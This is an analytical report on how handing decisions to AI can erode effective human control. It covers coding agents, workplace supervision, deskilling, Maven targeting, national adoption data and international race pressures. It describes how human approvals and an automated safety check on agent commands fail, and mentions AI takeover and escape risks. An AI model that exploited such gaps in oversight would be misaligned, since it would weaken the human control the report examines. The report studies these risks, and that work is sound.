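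In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, during which the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product.

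That change let the automated check replace most human approvals by default from August 2026, though users can switch back. Anthropic made it after finding that users, like the officials in the tax office example, had stopped reading what they approved.

This may still have given users more control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because someone who wants working software and no deleted files is more likely to get both with a check that catches 89% of dangerous commands. But users now depend on one AI system to supervise another, and in the experiment about one command in ten got past both the testers and the automated check.

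Experienced users of Claude Code had already moved away from approving each step. Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the time from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

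People seem to shift from approving an AI's actions to monitoring them, which can work well if they notice problems in time. On complex tasks, Claude stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. Human control therefore depends partly on the AI recognising when it is unsure.

Other developers struggle to keep up with code review. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data on 22,000 developers collected by Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of code changes that nobody reviewed rose by 31.3%. Osmani finds this figure the hardest to dismiss "because nobody chose it" and reviewers just could not keep pace. In a survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who considered supervision more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand.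 When asked about giving agents more autonomy, 59% of respondents wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

### Supervising AI in other jobs

In October, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) discussed the gradual disempowerment hypothesis alongside a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies. That study, Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), came out in April. It examines whether generative AI can improve jobs and does not test the hypothesis.

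Armstrong, Shah and their team interviewed managers, technical leaders and workers in healthcare, retail, manufacturing and finance. Across the uses of AI they studied, people moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. At an insurer called Epsilon in the study, field agents searched through manuals to judge the risk of a property. The company wanted AI to gather the information and suggest an assessment, which the agents would review. Some customer service workers now oversee a chatbot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves.

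Supervision can be skilled work, as it is in a nuclear power station, or as tedious as checking text all day. The researchers found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some tools let novices do work that used to take experience, while others required the person checking to have at least as much expertise as before. Under Epsilon's plan, junior staff would rely on the tool instead of asking senior colleagues, which raises a problem when those colleagues eventually have to be replaced.

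Armstrong and Shah stress that employers have a lot of choice about how to use AI. This is only weak evidence against the idea that competition forces all employers to use AI in the same way, because the study covers early experiments. Many of the tools only drafted text for people to edit, so a company risked little by using them differently from its rivals.

### Lost skills

Doctors provide some of the best evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the rate was about a fifth lower, at 22.4%. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so part of the fall may have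 had other causes.

In a position paper described by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that long periods of automation can erode the skills people need to supervise it.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, as a partial remedy for the loss of skill that constant use of automated systems could cause. Doctors could likewise do one examination in five without AI, but if the AI helps, their hospital would have to accept somewhat worse results in those examinations.

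### The Maven system in the Iran war

Some governments plan to let AI run much of their administration, but the hardest test so far of whether people with formal control also have effective control is military. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helps US forces combine intelligence, identify targets and plan strikes. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, which Newsweek published in November 2026, covers both Maven's use in the war and the Minab strike.

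The cause of the school strike is disputed. Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

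If Amodei is right about the final decision, the military kept formal control. Promises of human control, like those governments make in declarations on military AI, may guarantee only formal control. To have effective control, the person approving the strike would also have needed enough time and independent information to discover that the building was a school, and the ability to stop the attack.

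The three reported causes have different implications. Outdated intelligence can lead a military to kill the wrong people without any AI involved, as when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after planners relied on outdated maps. If people ignored warnings, that would suggest they had the information they needed and failed to use it. Over-reliance on AI would be a passive loss of control and could also explain why people ignored the warnings.

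A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the pace of the strikes doesn't show how much of the decision was left to AI, because many teams work at the same time and planners may have studied some targets for months. An earlier report gives a better idea of how Maven changes the work. In 2024 an operator told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At 80 an hour, he would have 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

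Outsiders know that Maven sped up the strikes, but not whether it weakened the judgement of the people who approved them. The Pentagon could help answer this by releasing the kind of evidence that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends for banks, such as how long each approval took, how often officers rejected a target and what the system showed them.

Working without Maven would also be difficult. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it in exercises could match a targeting staff of roughly 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A commander who switched it off would have to find many more staff or strike fewer targets. Striking fewer targets is always possible, but it is hard to choose against an enemy that is also moving fast.

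### Decisions that people took back

Organisations have sometimes reversed a handover within weeks. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI system was answering calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing and managers had to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and let the workers keep their jobs.

When England cancelled school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, its exam regulator set students' grades with a statistical formula much simpler than today's AI. The formula lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days after the results came out, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

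In both cases the system had visibly failed, and people could still replace it. The bank still had its experienced staff, and the teachers had already submitted their grades. A reversal would be much harder for an organisation whose AI had done the work for ten years, and there are no good examples of such a reversal yet.

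## How unevenly countries are adopting AI

Researchers have studied the handover of decisions to AI mostly in a few rich countries, especially the United States, where most leading AI developers are based. But people in several smaller countries are much more likely to use AI than Americans. Countries also rank differently depending on whether one counts the people who use AI or the work they hand over to it.

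### The share of people who use AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 147 economies. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during the quarter. Microsoft bases the estimates on anonymised data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population.

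| Economy | First half of 2025 | Latest figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 59.4% | 73.3% (second quarter) |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 64.3% (second quarter) |
| France | 40.9% | 49.6% (second quarter) |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 40.6% (second quarter) |
| United States | 26.3% | 33.0% (second quarter) |
| Japan | 16.7% | 24.7% (second quarter) |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% (first quarter) |
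| China | 15.4% | 16.4% (first quarter) |
| Cambodia (lowest) | 4.6% | 5.7% (first quarter) |
| World | 15.1% | 18.8% (second quarter) |

The second-quarter figures come from two news reports on Microsoft's September edition, one in Thai from the news site RYT9 (2026) and one in Chinese from 凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

The United States and China build the strongest models, but the United States ranks 21st by this measure and China is slightly below the world average. The top five are the UAE, Singapore, Ireland, France and Norway. None of them has a frontier developer, though the UAE and France have companies that build their own models.

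Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI research, investment, policy and public opinion, also finds that the country that leads AI development does not lead adoption. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote that this finding "stopped me cold." The report ranks the United States 24th, at 28.3%, which is exactly Microsoft's result for the second half of 2025, so the two rankings probably use the same data and do not independently confirm each other.

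Other ways of counting give very different levels of AI use. NORC found that 62% of American adults used AI at least sometimes in their personal lives in November 2025, more than twice Microsoft's estimate for that period. China's official internet statistics agency, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, over a third of the population, while Microsoft's estimate for working-age people was about 15%. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and some countries receive a regional average. That is why Ghana, Niger, Nigeria and nine other West African countries all have the same estimate, 10.1%.

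There is also some reason to doubt the UAE's figure. Many residents are migrants who work in construction or as domestic staff, so it would be surprising if nearly three-quarters of working-age people used AI. Still, the UAE's lead over the United States is so large that a moderate error would not reverse it.

### Whether the gap is widening

Microsoft compares the Global North, meaning mostly rich industrialised countries, with the Global South, which covers most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the North and 13.1% in the South used AI, a gap of 9.8 percentage points. By the second quarter of 2026, the shares had risen to 28.8% and 16.2%, and the gap had grown to 12.6 points.

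In relative terms, the gap has hardly changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start of this period and 1.78 times as likely at the end. In early 2026, adoption rose by 2.8 percentage points in the North and 1.3 in the South, which Microsoft described as growing "more than twice as fast" in the North. Relative to existing adoption, however, the increases were 11% and 9%. In the following quarter, both were about 5%.

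If the South keeps adding about three points a year, it will reach the North's current level in four years. For the question of control, this delay matters more than the ratio between the two, because it determines how long some societies could watch others rely on AI before doing so themselves. But the four-year figure is an average over very different countries, and chatbot use is a poor guide to when a government or a bank will hand over its decisions.

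### Why some countries use AI more

Many people in poorer countries cannot get online or lack the skills to use AI. About 90% of people in the Global North have internet access and 70% also have basic digital skills, compared with 66% and 48% in the Global South. Among people with those skills, roughly 39% use AI in the North and 32% in the South. If the South had the North's level of skills and still 32% of skilled people used AI, the share of its population using AI would rise from about 15% to 22%. This rough calculation suggests that access and skills account for more than half of the gap in AI use. Electricity is a smaller obstacle for individuals, since 89% of people in the South have it, though Microsoft notes that the supply is often unreliable.

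A shortage of computing power probably holds back governments more than individuals. Someone in Nairobi can use a chatbot that runs in another country, but a health ministry may want to keep its patients' records on computers in its own country. Some foreign models are also unavailable in certain countries for legal or political reasons.

Income helps explain who has access, but many countries don't fit the pattern. In the first quarter of 2026, a larger share of people used AI in Jordan and Vietnam than in Japan, and a larger share in Hungary than in Denmark. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the leading countries' success to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI. This is plausible for the UAE and Singapore, but Microsoft sells AI to governments, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

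Language may be part of the reason Japan started so low. On a standard test of general knowledge, an OpenAI model from 2023 answered about 70% of questions correctly in English but only 50% in Japanese. By August 2025 a newer model was slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. The share of people using AI has since grown quickly in Japan and in South Korea, where use of ChatGPT surged after OpenAI released a model with much better Korean. Other things changed at the same time, including government policy and the popularity of AI-generated images, so it is hard to say how much language contributed. Language cannot explain why the French use AI more than the British or Americans do.

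A country's mix of industries also affects how much it uses AI, because today's AI is more useful to a programmer or an accountant than to a farmer. This could widen the gap between countries even if everyone had the same access, since in a country where most people farm, fewer workers have a reason to use AI every day and fewer offices could come to depend on it.

Strict laws do not seem to stop individuals from using AI. Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands are in the top ten despite following the European Union's rules on data protection and AI. Those rules mainly restrict what organisations may do to people, so they are more likely to limit how much a bank delegates to AI than how many of its customers use a chatbot.

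Attitudes toward AI are also a poor guide to how much people use it. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) similarly reports that in Gallup's survey of 37 countries, optimism outweighed concern overall but worry was high in the West. Yet half of working-age people in Ireland and France use AI, compared with about a fifth in Brazil and Mexico. People in the more nervous countries evidently use AI anyway, as do many of the Americans who tell pollsters it is developing too fast.

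Attitudes might have more influence on growth. Thailand and Turkey, where earlier surveys found strongly positive views, had some of the fastest growth in users between early 2025 and early 2026, at 36% and 30%. But Thailand started from a usage rate of only 9%, so its 36% growth was a rise of only about three points.

### Whole tasks or a little help

Microsoft's figures count someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months the same as someone who has AI do a whole job every day. Anthropic's data better reflects the amount of use. Anthropic divides each country's share of all Claude use by that country's share of the working-age population, so a country with 6% of the use and 2% of the working-age population would score 3.

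Anthropic's *Economic Index* found that the United States accounted for 21.6% of Claude use in September 2025, with India second. But India scored only 0.27 for use per head, and Nigeria scored 0.2. The index also found a strong link between use and income. *Claude AI Usage by Country*, by the blogger muratesmer (2026), gives per-head scores for the index's January 2026 edition of 4.90 for Israel, 4.19 for Singapore and 3.69 for the United States.

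The United States thus ranks much higher in this index than in Microsoft's. One explanation is that a fairly small share of Americans use AI, but those who do use it heavily. Another is that Claude is especially popular with programmers, since coding made up 36% of its use in the September sample. The index covers only Claude, so a country whose people prefer ChatGPT or a Chinese assistant would score low however much they used AI.

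Anthropic measures depth by whether users hand Claude a complete task or work on it with Claude. The share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% during 2025. After adjusting for the kinds of task, Anthropic found that people in countries with low use per head were more likely to hand over complete tasks, while people in countries with high use more often learned from Claude or went back and forth with it.

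Broader adoption may therefore go with shallower adoption, as in the example of two countries with a hundred agencies each. The reason is unclear. Where few people use Claude, those who do may be unusually confident with technology, or may use it for work that no colleague can help with. Experience could also teach people to check Claude's work more, though experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps and instead interrupt more often.

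The comparison may already be out of date, because it predates the rapid growth of AI agents. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chat and office tools, and about two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task. For example, people typically went through 13 rounds with Claude to produce a blog post in chat, but wrote only one prompt to produce one in Claude Code.

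If this holds generally, how deeply a country delegates to AI will depend partly on how quickly its workers move from chatbots to agents. Limited evidence suggests that Japan, where overall AI use is modest, is moving fast in software. Microsoft reports that Japanese developers uploaded 129% more code changes to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, than a year earlier, compared with 78% more worldwide. That figure includes code people wrote themselves.

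Delegation may also make people like AI more. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who used it in the most automated way expected it to take over more of their tasks within a year, but were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Respondents chose to use Claude and answer the survey, so they may have been optimistic to begin with. But if their confidence is typical, people in the countries that delegate most could be the least likely to want to take control back from AI.

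Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic measures effective control. Someone who has AI translate a menu delegates the whole task but loses nothing important, while a minister who spends an hour discussing a budget with an AI system may look like a careful collaborator but be unable to judge its advice. To compare control across countries, researchers would need to know how often officials overrule AI systems, how many staff can still do the work unaided, and how long an agency would take to recover if it switched off its AI systems.

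The existing data also leaves out the systems that matter most. Microsoft counts the use of selected websites and apps, but not AI built into other software. A country could hand its entire tax system to AI and its score would stay the same if officials didn't use those websites or apps.

### What governments have chosen

National policies give a better idea of what governments want to delegate, though a plan is weak evidence of what will happen.

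| Government | Policy | What it targets or limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Run half of public services with AI agents within two years | Depth: AI carries out the service itself |
| China | "AI Plus": spread AI agents and smart devices to over 70% use by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 | Breadth, across industry, consumption and government |
| Albania | Name an AI system, Diella, minister for public procurement | Authority over government contracts |
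| European Union | Restrict decisions made solely by automated means | Delegation of decisions with serious effects on people |

The UAE's plan goes furthest towards the later stages of the tax office example. How far it goes depends on which half of its services the government chooses. AI could renew parking permits and trade licences with little risk, but letting it decide who may stay in the country would put a great deal at risk. Two years is also a short time to run AI alongside officials and find out where they disagree.

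The UAE also resembles the rentier state described by supporters of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. It has large oil revenues and no personal income tax, and most of its residents are foreigners who cannot vote. If an AI agent treated them badly, they would have fewer ways to force a change than people in Norway or France. But the UAE competes for foreign workers, who can leave, so its government has a reason to keep services good.

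China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set out the AI Plus targets in August 2025. China could meet them without giving up much control, since a factory that buys a smart camera and ignores its output would presumably still count. But Chinese officials often advance by meeting targets, and a mayor with a 2027 deadline has more reason to install AI quickly than to make sure staff can overrule it. This resembles Christiano's worry about goals that are easy to measure, except that here people are pursuing the goals.

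In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, previously an assistant on the government's website, as a virtual minister that would make public tenders free of corruption. Only about 18% of working-age Albanians used AI in early 2026, close to the world average. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human kept formal control. Effective control depends on who can inspect Diella's recommendations and whether officials feel free to reject them.

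Rama's purpose also shows why people who distrust their institutions may want to hand decisions to AI. A company that has lost contracts to a minister's relatives may prefer to have an AI system decide, even if nobody fully understands it. But whoever builds the system and chooses its criteria could favour relatives too.

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The law makes exceptions for decisions that the person has explicitly consented to, that are necessary for a contract, or that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

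An organisation might try to escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. A human signature at the end therefore did not settle the matter. By the same reasoning, the tax officials who approve the AI's drafts by default in the third stage might not count as having made the decision.

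The exceptions still leave governments considerable freedom. Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue fully automated assessments, which they do with conventional software. Taxpayers who want an official to look at their case can write an explanation in a free-text box on the return.

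## The argument that the fastest adopters set the pace

The European Union can limit what its own lenders and public agencies hand over to AI, but not what the United States, China or the UAE hand over. If those countries grow richer or stronger by delegating more, European governments may loosen their rules to keep up, even if most Europeans would rather keep them. In this way, one country willing to give up effective control could oblige others to give it up too.

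Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give more power to AI. They think the advantage of moving first will be especially large in military technology, economic planning and diplomacy. They also see this as a problem for their own proposals, because if only some countries gave up the gains from AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies could be the ones whose citizens had the least influence.

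The argument is older than the worry about AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that people can make uncompetitive choices for a while, but economic and military competition limits the outcome in the long run. They also quote MacInnes and co-authors (2024), who wrote that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

### Armies, exports and investment

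The pressure is most direct in war. Suppose a missile takes 90 seconds to reach a warship, and an officer needs 40 seconds to confirm each threat before the ship fires at it. The crew can deal with two missiles, but if an enemy can launch ten at once, the navy has to let a computer fire without confirmation or expect to lose ships, whatever its admirals think of automated weapons. Navies have already made this choice. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming missiles, has had an automatic mode since about 1980. But Phalanx also shows that delegation can stay within one narrow task for decades.

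Rivalry can also lead officials to accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that any chance above three in a million of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who expected to lose an AI race might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control. They are describing AI that improves itself without human help, which is far riskier than automating a ministry. Officials willing to take that risk would readily accept smaller handovers, whose risks are harder to see.

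Export competition would spread adoption more slowly. If insurers in one country used AI to settle claims at a fifth of the cost, foreign insurers would lose customers and ask their governments for permission to do the same. But countries do not compete quite as firms do, as the economist Paul Krugman argued in a 1994 essay. A country that is worse than its rivals at everything can still trade, while a firm in that position goes bankrupt.

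Suppose that people in a fast-adopting country need 1 hour to draft a contract and 4 hours to make a tonne of cheese, while people in a slow one need 10 hours for the contract and 8 for the cheese. If a tonne of cheese sells for two contracts, the fast country can get it with 2 hours of drafting instead of 4 hours of cheesemaking, and the slow country can get two contracts with 8 hours of cheesemaking instead of 20 hours of drafting. Both gain from trading, so the slow country will have something to sell. It may still be poorer than it was before its rival improved, and its lawyers will have to find other work. Cheap exports therefore put more pressure on particular industries than on whole countries, though a government may find it hard to ignore those industries.

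Pressure from investors might be harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour firms that run on AI, because such firms can copy their workers instead of training new ones. By the same reasoning, investors would favour countries where more firms run on AI. A pension fund with $100 million would have about $265 million after 20 years if it earned 5% a year at home, but about $560 million if it earned 9% abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's strength may come to depend on how many AI chips it has. A country that lost investment would then lose labour too.

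Corporate tax rates give some idea of how strong this pressure can be. The average official rate around the world fell from about 40% in 1980 to less than 25% today, partly because governments were competing for investment. But it has not fallen to zero, and rates still differ widely between countries. A slow adopter would also benefit somewhat from money that moved abroad, since its pensioners would collect the higher returns.

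### The race as official policy

The US military has adopted much of this argument as policy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, called military AI a race in which "speed wins". It told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Under the memorandum, commanders are to have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. One of the seven leading projects is to develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

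Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has also said that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts AI, not by how reliable the AI is. That is slightly unfair, because the memorandum also calls for measures of "mission impact". But deployments are much easier to count than improvements in officers' decisions, so the department could easily end up rewarding speed.

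The memorandum says that the United States is already ahead. In the simplest version of the argument, a leader pressures reluctant followers to keep up, but here the leader cites its followers as a reason to hurry. Two countries could each speed up for fear of the other, even if neither wants to set the pace.

None of this proves that a slower military would lose. A department that wants money and fewer rules has reason to describe the world as a race, and governments can be wrong about their rivals. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was ahead, and the United States built more missiles partly because of that belief. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which both teams agreed that faster development was crucial, and one considered technological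 inferiority the most dangerous risk. But the teams disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would make the country safer or lead to escalation.

### How one country could tip the rest

Whether one fast adopter can pull other countries along depends on how reluctant each of them is. In the best-known example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), a hundred people each join a riot once enough others have joined. If one person needs nobody else to start, another needs one rioter, another needs two, and so on up to 99, all hundred will riot. If the person who needed one rioter needs two instead, only the instigator riots. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper might describe the first as a mob and the second as peaceful apart from one troublemaker.

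The same idea works for countries. As an illustration, with invented numbers, take five countries that each delegate a certain kind of decision to AI when

1.5 + the number of other countries already delegating > the country's own reluctance

The 1.5 stands for the benefits a country gets from delegating whatever other countries do, such as lower costs. Each country that delegates adds one unit of pressure on the rest.

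| Reluctance of the five countries | What happens | Countries that delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.5 is not enough for anyone to start | None |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | The least reluctant country starts, pressure rises to 2.5, and each country tips the next | All five |
| 1, 3, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | One country starts, but a pressure of 2.5 moves nobody else | One |

The average reluctance is 3 in every row, so an opinion poll that reported only the average would give the same result for all of them. The outcome depends on how reluctance is spread, and especially on whether there is a gap just above the least reluctant country. The fastest adopter may therefore matter less than the next country in line. In the bottom row, if one of the countries with a reluctance of 3 elected a government more willing to delegate and its reluctance fell to 2.4, all five would end up delegating. In the middle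 row, if the country with a reluctance of 2 rose to 2.6, the process would stop after one country.

The example also suggests why it could be hard to reverse delegation. Suppose all five countries with a reluctance of 3 had already started to delegate. Each would face a pressure of 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 and would keep delegating, although none would have started alone. They might all prefer to stop together, which is the argument for a treaty.

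The model simplifies the pressure countries would put on each other. The United States would count for more than Luxembourg, and a country might respond to an exaggerated idea of what others are doing. China's AI Plus targets, for example, could alarm other governments even if Chinese factories met them mainly on paper. The model also assumes that each additional country that delegates to AI adds to the pressure on the rest, which isn't obviously true. If most countries automated their customer service, a country that kept human agents might attract customers.

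### Two hundred years of technology adoption

Historical evidence suggests that rivalry makes countries adopt technology faster. In *Technological Change and the International System*, the political scientists Milner and Solstad studied twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. They found that countries adopted technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among states, and that changes in the balance of power tended to come before changes in the speed of adoption.

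Their explanation starts at home. New technology threatens established firms, which press the government to block it, while consumers want it. In the authors' model, the government weighs the support that each side offers against the danger of a dispute with another country, whose strength it cannot know in advance. Adopting more technology improves its chances in that dispute. The authors measure how competitive the world is by

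τ = p / γ

where p is the chance of a dispute and γ is how widely countries differ in strength. As τ rises, the government gains more by supporting new technology. The established firms also resist less, because they too would suffer if the country lost.

The γ in this formula counts against the idea that a single country far in the lead would force all the others to follow. If countries differ greatly in strength, the weaker side in most disputes will back down anyway, so a little more technology makes no difference to it. Milner and Solstad suggest that when a few countries have a large advantage, the others are less interested in spending resources to catch up. By this reasoning, a country would feel more pressure from a rival slightly ahead in military AI than from one far ahead. Differences in power can therefore weaken the kind of chain reaction that differences in reluctance can start,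 as in the example of the five countries.

Soviet industrialisation is a grim example of something effective becoming mandatory. Milner and Solstad quote Joseph Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and "must make good this distance in 10 years". Soviet factories did produce enough tanks to help defeat the German invasion that began ten years later, but the forced collectivisation of farms that accompanied industrialisation led to a famine that killed millions.

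Milner and Solstad's study supports the claim that rivalry speeds up the use of technology, but it cannot show that rivalry would make governments give up control to AI. It tries to explain why adoption speeds up around the world in some periods, not why a particular country copies a particular rival. The balance of world power has also changed only a few times in two centuries, and many other things changed with it. Finally, a government that adopts a technology like the telephone still makes its own decisions.

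### The price of holding back

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much growth a country might lose by refusing to let AI work on its own. It compares two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people in both, and can grow in number.

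Both worlds use a standard equation for what an economy produces:

output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and L is labour. L includes only people in Tool World, but in Agent World it also includes AI agents, each doing the work of 1 to 10 people. Agents also work as researchers and so raise A faster, although new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. The number of agents depends on how much computing power the country buys and how many agents that computing power can run.

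Nobody knows most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values. Investment in computing, for example, ranged from 0.3% to 10% of GDP. On average, the economy grew by 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. A few runs with explosive growth raised that average, and the median difference was 2.6 points. The difference was more than 10 points in some runs, but in about 2% of all runs Tool World grew slightly faster, because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

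A difference of 3.8 points sounds small, but it compounds. If the slower economy grows by 2% a year, the gap widens like this:

| Years of holding back | Faster economy's lead at a gap of 3.8 points | Lead at a gap of 2.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 44% | 29% |
| 20 | 108%, or about 2.1 times as large | 65% |

Sytsma puts the figure higher, with Agent World about 3.6 times as large by 2045. That is the average of the ratios from all the runs, including some in which Agent World became hundreds of times larger, so 2.1 is a better guide to what the average growth rates imply. The table also overstates the early losses from holding back. In most runs, Agent World took 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead, so a country could lose little by holding back for a while, but its losses could then grow quickly.

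The study also estimates that holding back until 2045 would be worthwhile if the benefits, such as safety, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025. The lower figure assumes a very cautious planner, who gives more weight to the runs in which agents add little. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest, since a catastrophe could cost far more. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output.

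These numbers are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Agent World assumes that the problem of making AI safe has been solved, that agents are at least as productive as the average worker, and that millions of people can change jobs without disruption. If people and AI turned out to need each other's help, growth would be much slower. Sytsma calls several of the most important inputs highly speculative or pure speculation.

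The model also contains only one economy, with no trade, no rivals and no exchange of ideas across borders. Milner and Solstad report that most countries get about 90% or more of their productivity growth from foreign technology. A country that kept people in charge could still buy a medicine that AI agents had designed elsewhere. Such imports would reduce what the country loses by holding back, perhaps by a lot, but would also make it more dependent on others.

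A country that restricts AI agents bears the full burden itself, but rivals could reduce the benefits, because a dangerous system that escaped from a foreign laboratory could still harm it. This is a strong reason to keep pace with faster adopters if the main danger is an AI takeover. It is a weaker reason if the main danger is passive loss of control, which happens largely inside each country. For example, a state that keeps enough trained tax officials will still be able to change its own tax system, whatever its neighbours do.

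Growth rose only slightly in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but where they made up over 90%, annual growth was more than 25 percentage points higher by 2045. This does not mean that a country must automate nearly everything to gain anything. In the model, agents take over research when they are cheap and plentiful, and such agents would also speed up growth in production. The runs do not show what would happen if a country with excellent agents capped their share at half.

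### Where the pressure is weaker

Countries and firms can fall behind competitors by delegating badly to machines, as well as by delegating too slowly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust it. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and another company soon acquired the firm.

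Even the Pentagon does not want speed regardless of the risk. A later US memorandum on national security requires military AI to be reliable, robust and steerable to the commander's intent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A public disaster could also make other countries more cautious. In the example where all five countries end up delegating, if a failure in the leading country raised the others' reluctance by 0.6, none of them would follow it.

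But people mostly respond to failures like these by building better systems. Patriot batteries are still in service, and firms still let software trade. Passive loss of control can also come from successful delegation. An agency whose AI is nearly always right will outperform its foreign counterparts for years while its staff forget how to do the work. Competition will reward this until something goes wrong that only people with those lost skills could have fixed.

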